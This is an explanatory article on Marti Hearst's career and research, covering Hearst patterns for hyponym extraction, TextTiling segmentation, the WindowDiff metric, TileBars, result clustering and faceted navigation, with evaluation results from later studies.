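# Marti Hearst: career and work in computational linguistics, search interfaces and human-AI interaction

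## Who is Marti Hearst, and what course has the career taken?

Marti A. Hearst is a computer scientist and a professor at the School of Information of the University of California, Berkeley. She is known for two methods she developed as a doctoral student in the early 1990s, which let a program extract useful information from ordinary text without understanding it. Hearst patterns are phrase templates, like "X such as Y", which signal that Y is a kind of X. TextTiling divides a long document into passages by subtopic. She is also known for research on how people search and what a search system should show them. SIGCHI (2017), the computer-human interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), calls her *Search User Interfaces* the first academic book on its topic.

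Hearst's work spans three fields with mostly separate conferences and journals. Computational linguistics is the study of human language using computer programs, and its applied side is called natural language processing. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about how much linguistic knowledge to write into a program by hand and how much to extract from large collections of text, called corpora. Hearst started out among those turning to corpora. Information retrieval is the study of how to find documents or passages that answer a person's need, and its most familiar product is the web search engine. Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the design and testing of the ways people use computers.

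### A change of field at Berkeley

Hearst earned all three degrees in computer science at Berkeley. The title page of the doctoral dissertation, *Context and Structure in Automated Full-Text Information Access* (1994), lists a B.A. from 1985 and an M.S. from 1989.

Michael Stonebraker, a Berkeley professor and database researcher, encouraged Hearst to go to graduate school in computer science, wrote what she calls "the crucial letter" and persuaded her to choose Berkeley. She earned her master's degree while working as his research assistant. Neurotree's *Marti A. Hearst*, a page in a user-edited academic family tree, dates the assistantship to 1986 to 1989. She then switched to studying language, but Stonebraker kept supporting her for a time, and she credits him with shaping her attitudes about how to do research.

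Robert Wilensky, who also chaired the department, supervised Hearst's Ph.D. The other committee members were Jerome Feldman and Ray Larson, an information retrieval specialist from Berkeley's library school. Hearst thanks Wilensky for letting her choose some of her own paths. Her interest in "big text" seems to have looked odd at first. Peter Norvig, an AI researcher who later became a director of research at Google, "tried hard not to look at me funny" when she first brought it up. She found more people who shared her interests elsewhere. Ken Church, a pioneer of corpus-based work, hosted her at AT&T Bell Laboratories for a summer visit, and she describes a 1990 symposium on text-based intelligent systems as a watershed in her research. On campus, she also learned from the linguists Charles Fillmore and George Lakoff and the philosopher John Searle.

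When Hearst wrote her dissertation, complete documents had only just become available online in quantity. Earlier searchable collections had consisted mostly of titles and abstracts, and researchers had built their retrieval methods around them. Hearst argued that a full text differs from an abstract in kind as well as length. Most content words in an abstract stand for something the document is really about, whereas a long document contains many words that have little to do with its main point. Her example is a 23-paragraph article from *Discover* magazine about the space probe Magellan's exploration of Venus. A reader who divided the article into segments found volcanic activity in paragraphs 8 to 11 and 19 to 21. Someone interested in volcanoes might be very glad of those seven paragraphs, but volcanism is not the main topic, so its vocabulary does not dominate the word counts, and a system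 that relies on the most frequent words will miss the article. A system that accepts any document mentioning volcanoes will also return every passing reference. Hearst therefore argued that "full text requires context", meaning that a better system has to distinguish main topics, subtopics and asides, and the searcher needs to see the context in which the query words occur.

The remaining chapters of the dissertation describe the tools. Besides TextTiling and a program that labels a document's main topics, Hearst built two displays. TileBars shows where the query words fall within each document. Cougar shows retrieved documents by their main topics, so that someone who typed "contaminants" could see which results concern nuclear power, food or oil spills. In a footnote in the first chapter, Hearst objects to the name "information retrieval" as too narrow and prefers "information access",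 because the field should also cover display, filtering and help with writing queries. Hearst was therefore already interested in interfaces before finishing the doctorate.

### Xerox PARC

Hearst also spent much of this time at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where researchers had developed much of the graphical computer interface in the 1970s. PARC supported her work from 1989 until she finished her dissertation. Per-Kristian Halvorsen invited her for the first summer. The invitation was slightly unlikely, because Halvorsen worked in Montague semantics, which uses formal logic to analyze the meaning of sentences, while Hearst by her own account offered "off-the-wall ideas about cognitive linguistics", a school that explains language through general habits of thought. Jan Pedersen, who led the information access project, answered her questions about statistics.

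PARC also had the Thursday Reading Group, which discussed computational linguistics and information access over the five years before 1994. Hearst names twenty other participants in the acknowledgements. They included Ronald Kaplan, Lauri Karttunen and Martin Kay, who had spent their careers on the formal description of grammar and word structure, and John Tukey, one of the best-known statisticians of the century. Doug Cutting, another participant, later wrote widely used open-source search software, and two others, Christopher Manning and Hinrich Schütze, wrote a standard textbook on statistical language processing. In 2011, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's international society, named Kaplan, Karttunen and Manning among its first seventeen Fellows.

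It is also a plausible source of the mixture in the dissertation. Linguists interested in structure, statisticians interested in counts and people who built search systems were reading the same papers together, at a time when few computer science departments could have assembled such a group. After the Ph.D., Hearst worked at PARC as a member of the research staff from 1994 to 1997.

### The School of Information

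Hearst then returned to Berkeley, though her main post was no longer in computer science. Her SIGCHI biography gives 1997 as the end of her PARC job but doesn't date the Berkeley appointment, so she most likely moved in or around that year. That timing fits the account of Michael Buckland, a former dean of the school, who dates its first new faculty appointments to 1996 in his memoir *The Berkeley School of Information* (2024).

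There had been none for a long time before that. The school began in 1918 as a programme of courses for librarians. A campus review in 1974 called it "a troubled institution in a troubled profession" and urged it to take on information technology and information services in general, and Buckland became dean in 1976 with a mandate to do so. But from 1983 to 1995 the university failed to appoint a regular full-time dean, and it refused to replace departing professors until it did. In the spring of 1993 the dean of Berkeley's Graduate Division froze student admissions, apparently expecting the school to close. Alumni and public agencies protested, and a planning group recommended an ambitious programme in information instead. On 1 July 1995 the school became the School of Information Management and Systems, with the economist Hal Varian as "Founding Dean".

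The university announced a new school, but Buckland strongly disputes that Varian had anything to found. He maintains that the Regents, the university's governing board, only amended a name in their standing orders, and that staff, students and eight tenured professors carried on as before. He was a party to the quarrel, but the wording of the amendment, which he reproduces, supports him. The continuity meant that Hearst already knew people at the school. Larson had sat on her committee, and she had thanked Buckland and his colleague William Cooper in her dissertation for their help.

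In *Information schools*, Buckland (2005) distinguishes these schools from computer science departments by what unifies each. He sees a computer science programme as applying algorithms to digital data and calls it "fundamentally not interdisciplinary", even if individual computer scientists collaborate widely. Library science, from which most information schools grew, is organised around the problem of what people know, want to know and need to know, and it borrows from statistics, linguistics, economics, law or any other field that helps. The 1993 plan for Berkeley named four central areas: networked information systems, information policy, user interfaces together with human factors, and information access and retrieval. The last two come close to describing Hearst's research, and the plan lists linguistics and artificial intelligence among the subjects on which retrieval should draw.

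Buckland's line is probably too sharp, since Hearst had written a dissertation that combined linguistics, retrieval and interface design inside a computer science department, with a professor from the library school on the committee. But she had needed PARC, Bell Laboratories and a good deal of personal initiative to combine these fields, whereas the school's planners had asked for that combination.

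The school has since shortened its name to the School of Information. Hearst is a professor there and also has a post in Berkeley's Computer Science Division. An older biography, Edge's *Marti Hearst*, describes that post as an affiliate appointment. More recent ones, such as TWIML AI's *Marti Hearst*, list her as a professor in both.

### Offices, honours and teaching

Hearst was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2018. The ACL dates from 1962, when its name also included "machine translation". It holds a large meeting each summer and sponsors two journals. Its members elect a vice-president-elect, who then becomes vice-president, president and past president in turn, so each person serves for a few years but is president for only one.

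The president works with an executive committee, which met by teleconference in March and in person in Melbourne in July, according to the ACL's *2018Q3 Reports* (2018). In the first half of that year, the committee passed nine resolutions. It approved the constitution and first board of an Asia-Pacific chapter; Europe had had a chapter since 1982 and North America since 1999. It also arranged training for those who would handle harassment complaints and created an award for distinguished service. The committee made these decisions jointly, and it is hard to tell how much Hearst contributed to any of them. Hearst's role in the society's software is a little clearer. Minutes from 2018 of NAACL, the North American chapter, mention that Hearst was looking into revamping the society's systems, in a discussion about how to assign reviewers and catch duplicate submissions. In June, the executive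 committee asked for candidates for information chair who could lead a software team. In December, Hearst announced in *The New ACL Anthology Director* that Matt Post had been chosen to run the society's online archive of papers.

Some of the people who served with her that year had connections to her earlier career. Schütze, from the Thursday Reading Group, was vice-president-elect, and Manning, another member, chaired the nominating committee. The treasurer, David Yarowsky, is also named in the 1994 acknowledgements.

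The honours came from four bodies, and the citations differ in what they pick out:

| Year | Honour | What the awarding body recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | ACM Fellow | "contributions to information retrieval and computational linguistics" |
| 2017 | SIGCHI Academy | research on search interfaces, text visualization, web usability and education |
| 2021 | SIGIR Academy | cumulative contributions to information retrieval |
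| 2022 | ACL Fellow | "significant contributions to semantics, discourse structure and text data mining" |

The ACM is the main international society for computing, and Fellow is its highest grade of membership, reserved for the top 1 percent of members, according to Berkeley Lab's *Kathy Yelick Named ACM Fellow*. Hearst was one of fifty new Fellows listed for 2013 in Communications of the ACM's *ACM Fellows Inducted*. Her citation, preserved in the author-index entry *Marti A. Hearst*, does not mention human-computer interaction (HCI). SIGCHI recognized her work in that field four years later by admitting her to its academy, an honorary group of people "who have led the shaping of the field", as quoted in HCI Bibliography's *SIGCHI Academy*. Georgia Tech's *IC Professor Thad Starner named to prestigious CHI Academy* (2017) reports that eight people joined that year. SIGCHI also credits Hearst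 with bringing user-centered design, which builds a system around the needs of its users, into a "technology-centered" federal agency.

The 2021 honour is weaker independent evidence than it appears. SIGIR, the ACM's special interest group on information retrieval, started its academy that year and chose the twenty inaugural members from people who already held its Salton Award or were ACM Fellows. Hearst qualified at least through the 2013 fellowship. Cooper, from the old library school, was also an inaugural member.

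The ACL fellowship, by contrast, came through a fresh nomination. The ACL (2022) chose eight Fellows that year, Schütze again among them. "Discourse structure" in Hearst's citation refers to how a text is connected beyond the single sentence, which is the subject of TextTiling. Hearst, a former president, may have had to wait until 2022 because of an eligibility rule. In January 2018, with Hearst in the chair, the executive ruled that nobody could become a Fellow while serving on it or on the nominating committee. Her predecessor as president, Joakim Nivre, then served a three-year term on that committee, and if Hearst did the same, she was ineligible through 2021.

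Her service to the three fields began long before the honours. She was program co-chair of the 1999 SIGIR conference and of the 2003 joint conference of Human Language Technology and the ACL's North American chapter, and from 2004 she sat on the editorial board of the ACM's journal of computer-human interaction. Edge also lists an IBM Faculty Award, an Okawa Foundation fellowship and a National Science Foundation CAREER award, which supports early-career researchers.

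Hearst has done research on teaching as well as teaching students herself. She co-founded Learning@Scale, an ACM conference on teaching very large numbers of people at once, chiefly online. In 2018 she won an Amazon research award, listed under conversational AI in Amazon Science's *Marti Hearst*, for a project on explaining mathematics problems to students through dialogue. Berkeley's students have given her four Excellence in Teaching awards, up from the two listed in her older biography at Edge. Her doctoral students included Cecilia Aragon, who finished in 2004 and became a professor at the University of Washington. Pistorius (2025), in *HCDE faculty honored with prestigious ACM SIGCHI Awards*, reports that SIGCHI has since given Aragon a Special Recognition.

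## How do Hearst patterns and TextTiling work, and how well have they lasted?

Programs that process language often need to know that one thing is a kind of another, for example that a penguin is a seabird or that a broken bone is an injury. The narrower term is called the hyponym and the broader one the hypernym. By the early 1990s, several research projects had extracted such pairs from electronic dictionaries, whose definitions follow a fairly regular format. But a dictionary has a fixed set of entries, and few dictionaries would include "broken bone". In *Automatic Acquisition of Hyponyms from Large Text Corpora* (1992), Hearst looked for the pairs in ordinary text instead.

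Her first example comes from an encyclopedia: "The bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang, is plucked". Most readers have never heard of a Bambara ndang, and many have only a vague idea of a bow lute, but they immediately conclude from the words "such as" alone that the ndang is a kind of bow lute. A program can reach the same conclusion by matching that phrase, without working out what the rest of the sentence means.

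Hearst listed six patterns of this sort. In the table, X is the narrower term and Y the wider one.

| Pattern | Example | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Y such as X | the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang | a Bambara ndang is a bow lute |
| such Y as X | such authors as Herrick, Goldsmith, and Shakespeare | Shakespeare is an author |
| X or other Y | bruises, wounds, broken bones or other injuries | a bruise is an injury |
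| X and other Y | temples, treasuries, and other important civic buildings | a temple is a civic building |
| Y, including X | common-law countries, including Canada and England | Canada is a common-law country |
| Y, especially X | European countries, especially France, England, and Spain | France is a European country |

Hearst set three conditions for a good pattern. It should occur often and in many kinds of text, it should almost always signal the relation, and a program should be able to recognize it with little or no knowledge supplied in advance. The third condition avoids circularity, because people collect these word pairs to build language-processing programs and shouldn't need such a program to collect them.

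Hearst noticed the first three patterns simply by reading. To find more, she sketched a procedure:

1. Choose a relation, such as "is a kind of".
2. Gather pairs of words known to stand in that relation, such as "England" and "country".
3. Find places in the corpus where the two words occur near each other, and record the surrounding words.
4. Look for what these places have in common, and propose the common features as a pattern.
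5. Use the new pattern to collect more pairs, and return to step 2.

She did this by hand, one pair at a time. "England" and "country" led her to "and other" and "including", while "tank" and "vehicle" led to "especially". She did not automate it, mainly because step 4 is "underdetermined". Sentences that mention England and a country share many features, and the procedure does not specify which of them make up the pattern. Later researchers avoided this problem by giving a program labelled examples to learn from. *BoostTaxo* (2026), a paper on building hierarchies of concepts, describes one such system, which learned its patterns from grammatically analyzed sentences.

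The procedure worked poorly for part-whole relations. The phrases Hearst found for them also expressed other relations, so they failed the second condition. She suggested that the "is a kind of" relation might be unusually easy in English because it involves naming.

### What the patterns found in an encyclopedia

Hearst tested only the first pattern, "such as", on 8.6 million words of Grolier's *Academic American Encyclopedia*. She compared the results with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that groups synonyms and arranges nouns in a hierarchy of kinds. WordNet then held about 34,000 noun forms, most of them single words, so she accepted only nouns with no modifiers except a few words like "some" and "other".

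Hearst extracted 152 relations from the encyclopedia's 7,067 sentences containing "such as", and 330 when she loosened the rule slightly to admit some two-word phrases. WordNet contained both words in 106 of the 152 relations, and it also contained the link between them in 61 of those 106.

The 61 out of 106 figure measures overlap with WordNet, so it does not mean the method was 58 percent accurate. For example, the encyclopedia gave both the albatross and the penguin as seabirds, but WordNet had only the albatross link. Hearst thought a program could use the method to find such gaps in a hand-built dictionary and suggest additions. She did not report an accuracy figure, but she judged the overall quality to be high.

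Some results were odd. The program listed "king" as a kind of "institution", which is metonymy, the use of one thing's name for something connected with it (the king for the monarchy). More often, the broader term was too vague. "Steatornis", a genus of bird, was listed as a kind of "species", probably because the previous sentence had already made clear which kind of species was meant. Other results depended on a point of view, such as "aircraft" as a kind of "target".

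The bigger difficulty was the low yield. Even in an encyclopedia, which explains what things are, the strict version found about 18 relations per million words. In some 20 million words of the *New York Times* it found 46 relations, or about two per million. Hearst expected looser restrictions and a better grammar to help. She also pointed out that a pattern can work from a single good sentence, if the text contains one, whereas statistical methods need many occurrences of a word.

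### Patterns against word distributions

Many researchers later turned to the statistical alternative, which represents a word by the contexts it appears in across a large corpus. In one version, the contexts of a narrow term should be roughly a subset of those of a wider one, since people could write most of what they write about cats about animals too. This method doesn't need a sentence that mentions both words.

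Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018), in *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, put the two approaches side by side. They ran an extended set of patterns over Wikipedia and a large collection of news text, and kept only pairs that at least two different patterns had found. This left about 431,000 distinct pairs. Raw counts favour common words, so that "France is a country" will turn up more often than "France is a republic" partly because "country" is the commoner word. One of their scores corrects for this:

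$$\text{pair score}=\log\frac{s_{xy}}{n_x\,w_y}$$

Here $s_{xy}$ is the share of all extractions with this pair, $n_x$ is the share with $x$ as the narrower term, and $w_y$ is the share with $y$ as the wider one. A pair scores high if it occurs more often than the frequencies of its two words would predict, and negative scores are set to zero.

The correction doesn't help with pairs that never matched a pattern. To score those, Roller and colleagues put the scores in a large table, with narrower terms down the side and wider terms along the top, and replaced it with a simpler approximation (a truncated singular value decomposition). Words that occur in similar patterns get similar rows in the approximation, so a missing pair can be scored using evidence from similar words.

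On BLESS, a standard set of word pairs, the smoothed patterns reached an average precision of 0.76, where 1 would mean that every true pair ranked above every false one. The best distributional method reached 0.19. Patterns scored higher on eight of the nine tests, though on one of these the margin was only 0.44 to 0.43. The exception was LEDS, where patterns scored 0.84 and the best distributional method scored 0.89. The false pairs in LEDS are random combinations of words, so a method can do well there just by detecting whether two words are related at all. BLESS also includes false pairs that are closely related, such as two animals, or a thing and its part, and the patterns are good at telling these apart from true pairs.

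Much of the improvement came from the smoothing. Without it, the best pattern score on BLESS was 0.49. So the 2018 result supports Hearst's claim that these phrases are reliable evidence, but overcoming their low yield took far more text and some later mathematics.

### Patterns after language models

*End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the smoothed patterns as a baseline for a new method of building ontologies, or hierarchies of concepts. The task was to rebuild Wikipedia's category system from its articles. For the new method, the researchers trained a language model, Mistral 7B, to write out pieces of the hierarchy. The pattern method had a considerable advantage because it was given the correct list of concepts and only had to link them.

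The patterns still scored lower than the trained model, with 0.538 against 0.915 on a measure that gives credit for links between near-synonyms, and 0.544 against 0.644 on one that compares each concept's surroundings in the two hierarchies. The same model without special training also beat the patterns on both measures. In a second test, on the subject categories of the preprint server arXiv, the patterns placed almost every concept under the same one or few parents and scored zero for links. Mistral 7B was a small model even in 2024, so a current model would probably beat the patterns by more.

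Researchers still cite the patterns, but newer methods outperform them. Kim and Joe (2026), in *Peeling the Matryoshka*, reused the 2024 baseline scores without running the patterns again. Their method trains a very small network to extract the hierarchy from embeddings, the lists of numbers a search system uses to represent meaning. It scored 0.885 on Wikipedia and 0.931 on arXiv for the surroundings measure. The arXiv result is better evidence that the method generalizes, because the network wasn't trained on those categories, though there were only 61 of them.

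Recent papers criticize Hearst patterns for limits that Hearst would have recognized in 1992. *SC-Taxo* (2026) describes rule-based systems as having sparse coverage and uses language models instead. *Extracting Abstraction Dimensions by Identifying Syntax Pattern from Texts* (2025) objects that the patterns work only within a single sentence and poorly on scientific, news and legal text, and cites an average best F-score (a combination of precision and recall) of 15 percent. The patterns had earlier found little in the *New York Times* as well. *Controlled Knowledge Engineering for Taxonomy Induction with Tool-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) raises a different objection, that someone may have only a list of terms to organize and no documents to search.

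The patterns are now mainly a historical starting point and a baseline. *Deep Learning and Natural Language Processing in the Field of Construction* (2025) still calls them the earliest and most popular handcrafted patterns for the task. They also have a practical advantage over a language model's answer, because anyone can look up the sentence an extracted pair came from.

### TextTiling step by step

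TextTiling also relies on surface evidence, but over whole pages. It grew out of Hearst's argument in her dissertation that searchers need to see their search terms in context. *TextTiling* (Hearst, 1997) gives the fullest account. She designed the method for explanatory texts, such as a long magazine article without headings, and it divides them into passages that are usually several paragraphs long.

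Linguists had found it very hard to define a topic, so Hearst took up a suggestion from some of them to look for the places where the topic shifts. She assumed that vocabulary changes when the subtopic does. One of her test texts, "Stargazers", is a 21-paragraph article about life on earth and other planets. The word "life" recurs through much of the article, so it is of little use for finding the divisions. But "binary", "trinary" and "orbit" are concentrated between sentences 58 and 78, where the article discusses systems of two or three stars.

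The program first removes very common words from consideration, reduces the others to their root forms, and cuts the text into sequences of 20 words. Hearst avoided real sentences because a long sentence and a short one would not give comparable scores. At each gap between two sequences, the program then compares the block of ten sequences before the gap with the block of ten after it. The blocks move along by one sequence at a time. The score for a gap is the cosine similarity of the two blocks:

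$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

Here $u_t$ is the number of times word $t$ occurs in the first block, and $v_t$ the number of times in the second. The score ranges from 0, for blocks with no words in common, to 1, for blocks that use the same words in the same proportions. The program smooths the scores by averaging each with its neighbours, so that a single odd sentence is less likely to look like a change of subject.

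A low score alone doesn't make a boundary, because some texts repeat themselves less than others throughout. The program instead measures how deep each valley is. From a given gap it climbs to the nearest peak on the left and the nearest peak on the right, and adds the two heights. Here are invented scores for seven successive gaps:

| Gap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
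| Smoothed similarity | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Depth score | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Gap 2 lies 0.40 below the peak on its left and 0.30 below the one on its right, so its depth is 0.70. The cutoff depends on the mean and standard deviation of the text's depth scores. Hearst's conservative version draws a boundary where the depth exceeds the mean minus half a standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.22 and the standard deviation is 0.34, so the cutoff is 0.05, and gaps 2 and 6 become boundaries. The liberal version subtracts a whole standard deviation. The tiny dip at gap 4 would then become a boundary too, but a separate rule prevents this by requiring at least three sequences between boundaries. Finally, the program moves each boundary to the nearest paragraph break.

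### How well it divides a text

Hearst asked seven technical researchers to mark where the topic changed in 12 magazine articles, most of them 1,800 to 2,500 words long. A paragraph break counted as a true boundary if at least three of the researchers marked it. Precision is the share of the program's boundaries that were true, and recall is the share of true boundaries that it found.

| | Precision | Recall |
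|---|---|---|
| Random boundaries | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| TextTiling, liberal cutoff | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| TextTiling, conservative cutoff | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Average reader | 0.83 | 0.71 |

TextTiling clearly did better than chance but clearly worse than human readers. Hearst chose the default settings after trying several on these same articles, which probably raised the program's scores a little, and each reader's own marks helped decide which boundaries counted as true, which raised the readers' scores. The readers agreed with one another only moderately. Many of the program's errors were near misses. Hearst's *Multi-Paragraph Segmentation of Expository Text* reports an earlier test on 13 texts, in which precision rose from 66 to 83 percent and recall from 61 to 78 percent if a boundary could be one paragraph off.

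One of the worst results came from a chatty article on surviving office politics. The article moved between anecdotes about men and anecdotes about women, and the best clues to these shifts were "he" and "she", which the program had removed as common words.

In search experiments that Hearst ran with Plaunt in 1993, comparing a query with passages worked better than comparing it with whole documents, but TextTiling's passages did not do significantly better than arbitrary blocks of about the same length. Hearst concluded that the improvement came from the passages' intermediate size. She thought subtopic boundaries might be more useful for showing results to people, as in her TileBars display, than for ranking documents.

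Choi later ran a harsher test in *Advances in domain independent linear text segmentation*, using several programs to find the joins in 700 artificial texts, each made from the openings of ten unrelated documents. Hearst's own program had an error rate of 43 to 49 percent, no better than random boundaries at about 47 percent, while Choi's method had an error rate of 10 to 18 percent. Hearst had already warned that joined articles violate TextTiling's assumptions, since a strong change of subtopic inside one article can outweigh a weak change between two similar ones. Still, in her own trial of the same task on 44 newspaper articles, the program could reach 67 percent precision and recall. Choi's result is good evidence that better methods existed by 2000, at least for finding the joins between documents.

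### WindowDiff

Choi's error rates came from a form of $P_k$, a measure that Beeferman, Berger and Lafferty had introduced because precision and recall treat a near miss as a complete failure. $P_k$ moves two points along the text, keeping them a fixed distance $k$ apart, usually half the average segment length. At each position, the program gets a penalty if its segmentation and the reference answer differ on whether the two points fall in the same segment.

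Pevzner and Hearst (2002), in *A Critique and Improvement of an Evaluation Metric for Text Segmentation*, showed that $P_k$ penalizes a missed boundary about twice as heavily as a false one. It can also miss errors in short segments, and it penalizes near misses too heavily compared with false boundaries. The underlying problem is that $P_k$ does not count boundaries. If the probe spans one true boundary and the program has marked two, the ends lie in different segments in both the true and the marked segmentation, so the extra boundary is not penalized.

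Their replacement, WindowDiff, counts:

$$\text{WindowDiff}=\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=1}^{N-k}\Big(\big|b(\text{ref}_i,\text{ref}_{i+k})-b(\text{hyp}_i,\text{hyp}_{i+k})\big|>0\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of sentences, and $b$ is the number of boundaries within the window, first in the reference and then in the program's answer. Each window where the two counts differ adds one error.

Pevzner and Hearst checked this with simulated texts of 1,000 segments. When they deleted about half the true boundaries, $P_k$ and WindowDiff both gave an error of 0.245. When they added false boundaries to about half the segments, $P_k$ fell to 0.128, while WindowDiff gave 0.240. They acknowledged one weakness of WindowDiff, that it penalizes an extra boundary equally whether it falls close to a true one or far away.

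### Segmentation now

WindowDiff has lasted better than TextTiling. It and $P_k$ remained standard measures of text segmentation into the 2020s, although researchers proposed alternatives. One objection is that both measures use only the positions of boundaries. They penalize merging two sections on nearly the same subject as much as merging two unrelated ones, although a human reader would mind the second much more. Newer measures therefore take the content of the segments into account.

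To segment text, newer programs typically replace word counts with sentence embeddings, which can capture the similarity between "physician" and "doctor". Some learn from documents that already have section headings, and others use a language model to mark the breaks. TextTiling survives as a simple method that needs no training. NLTK, a free Python library for language processing, includes WindowDiff and a *TextTiling* module that implements the method from the 1997 article.

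The question of how to divide documents for retrieval has also come back. Systems that look up documents for a language model first have to split them into passages. Many use fixed-length blocks, which take little computation and which Hearst and Plaunt could not significantly beat in 1993.

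## What did Hearst learn about how people search?

In the early 1990s, many search systems ranked their results, and researchers worked hard on the ranking formulas. Hearst argued in her dissertation that much of this effort was misplaced. She cited a 1981 experiment in which Noreault and colleagues tried 37 ways of weighting words together with 64 ways of combining the weights. The best combinations did only about 20 percent better than random order, and no single one stood out. Hearst suspected that there was no correct order. A long document can match a query in many different ways, and a single score doesn't show which.

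Hearst gave the example of searching a collection of conference announcements for "image" and "network". The search system, WAIS, returned 164 titles with a score beside each. A searcher could not tell from the scores how much any announcement discussed either subject. Someone who wanted a lot about images and only a little about networks could not ask for that. Hearst thought that letting people weight the words themselves would not help much, because they find it hard to guess the right weights. She wanted the system to show people how each document matched and let them choose.

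### TileBars

TileBars was her attempt at such a display. It shows a rectangle next to each title, with longer rectangles for longer documents. The columns of the rectangle represent the passages that TextTiling has found, in order. The searcher types the query as a few short lists of related words, and each list has its own row. The darker a square, the more often words from that list occur in that passage, from white for none to black for eight or more.

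In her 1997 article, Hearst used a query about automated systems for medical diagnosis, made up of three lists of terms: "patient, medicine, medical", "test, scan, cure, diagnosis" and "software, program". One article, "VA automation means faster admissions", had matches throughout all three rows of the display, one for each list, so it was probably relevant. Another, which began "It's hard to ghostbust a network", was about diagnosis by computer, but the display showed that it mentioned medicine only in passing. Clicking on a square opened the document at the corresponding passage.

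The dissertation has a case where word counts alone would mislead. Hearst searched computer magazines for "cd-rom" and "game", and two of the results looked about equally promising:

| | "cd-rom" | Passages with "cd-rom" | "game" | Passages with "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document 2238 | 13 times | 10 of 25 | 2 times | 2 of 25 |
| Document 2003 | 9 times | 2 of 20 | 3 times | 3 of 20 |

Document 2003 was a string of unrelated news items, and the two words never appeared in the same passage. Document 2238 described uses of CD-ROMs, including a golf game.

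TileBars also let searchers filter documents. In the medical example, the searcher had asked for documents with diagnosis words in at least 30 percent of their passages. Other settings controlled the minimum number of matches and how many passages had to contain words from all the lists. Hearst admitted in a footnote that these settings were probably "too complicated for a typical user" and began experimenting with ways to set them automatically.

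She expected people to become fluent in reading the bars "with very little exposure", but the dissertation supports this only with her own reading of examples. *Information Visualization for Search Interfaces*, a chapter of her later book (Hearst, 2009), describes tests by other researchers, which had mixed results. Reiterer and colleagues gave 40 students and university staff several ways of viewing results. Most ranked a table with sortable columns first, a colored version of TileBars second and an ordinary web-style list third. But people finished their tasks fastest with the ordinary list, and TileBars did not make them significantly more successful. In a test of a more compressed display, 11 of 18 computer science students didn't notice the graphic.

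Hearst also changed her mind about using shades of gray. She had chosen them because psychological research suggested that people would read them more accurately than colors, but later work convinced her that people's preference for color mattered more.

### Scatter/Gather

A system can also make a long list of results easier to judge by sorting it into groups. *Scatter/Gather*, by Cutting, Karger and colleagues, had introduced an automatic way of doing this for large collections. The method's four inventors, who did not include Hearst, all belonged to the Thursday Reading Group at PARC. Their program compares documents by the words they contain, divides them into clusters, and shows each cluster as a set of typical words and titles. The user picks the promising clusters, and the program pools their documents and divides them again.

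*Scatter/Gather Browsing Communicates the Topic Structure of a Very Large Text Collection* (Pirolli, Schank, Hearst and colleagues, 1996) found that people who browsed clusters of documents learned something about what the collection contained, but were worse at finding relevant documents than people who could type a query.

The "cluster hypothesis" is the idea that relevant documents resemble one another more than they resemble irrelevant ones. Earlier researchers had mostly tested it by clustering a whole collection in advance, with disappointing results. In *Reexamining the Cluster Hypothesis* (1996), Hearst and Pedersen ran the search first and clustered only the results, so the groups could depend on the query. When they searched for "auto", "car", "vehicle" and "electric", one cluster was about alternative-energy cars. When they replaced "electric" with "safety", that cluster disappeared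 and two clusters about car safety appeared.

They tested the method on 49 queries and more than two gigabytes of news, magazine and government text, using existing judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. For each query they took the top 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 results and divided them into five clusters. The relevant documents tended to fall in the same cluster. For the 29 queries with at most 20 relevant documents among the top 250, the best cluster held an average of 80 percent of those documents, compared with 32 percent expected by chance.

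Hearst and Pedersen then ranked the documents in the best cluster by closeness to the query and compared them with the same number of documents from the top of the original list. The scores below are average precision, and they are low because every relevant document missing from a set counts as zero.

| Results clustered | Original list | Best cluster | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 53% |
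| 250 | 0.027 | 0.044 | 64% |
| 500 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 19% |

These figures assume that the searcher always opens the best cluster. To test this, Hearst and Pedersen looked at which clusters four Berkeley graduate students chose in a separate search experiment. In 31 of 38 cases, the students' choice included the cluster with the most relevant documents. However, in 16 of the 38 they chose two or three clusters, which made it easier to include the best one. When they chose only one, they picked the best in 15 of 22 cases. This is well above chance, but four students are a small sample.

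By the time she wrote her book, Hearst was less enthusiastic about clustering. In *Integrating Navigation with Search* (Hearst, 2009), she concludes that people often find clusters hard to understand. An article about the emissions of Japanese cars could belong with articles on Japan, energy or law, but most clustering programs put it in only one group. The labels can also be incoherent. A search for "cats" on the clustering engine Clusty produced "Kittens" and "Animals" side by side. In the studies she reviewed that compared clusters with categories someone had designed, people did better with the designed categories or preferred them.

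Clusters do have the advantage of reflecting current events. In September 2005, shortly after Hurricane Katrina, Clusty's first cluster for "New Orleans" was "Hurricane", while Google's category system for travel destinations offered the usual categories of dining, lodging and attractions.

### Faceted navigation and Flamenco

Designed categories cause trouble too if they all have to fit into one hierarchy. Hearst's example is Yahoo's old web directory, which mixed places, activities and types of business in a single tree. To reach a certain kayaking company, a person had to click through "Regional", "U.S. States", "California", "Cities", "Lotus", "Business and Shopping" and "Paddling". Going through "Recreation" and "Outdoors" led to other kayaking sites but not to this one.

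Faceted navigation gives each of these its own set of categories, called a facet, and an item can have labels from all of them. For instance, a woodcut by Inoue Yasuji of a shrine in the snow has the label "woodcut" under media, "Japan" under location and "lantern" under objects. Someone can start from any of these labels and add others in any order, or type a keyword at any point. The system shows how many items each remaining category would give and leaves out those that would give none.

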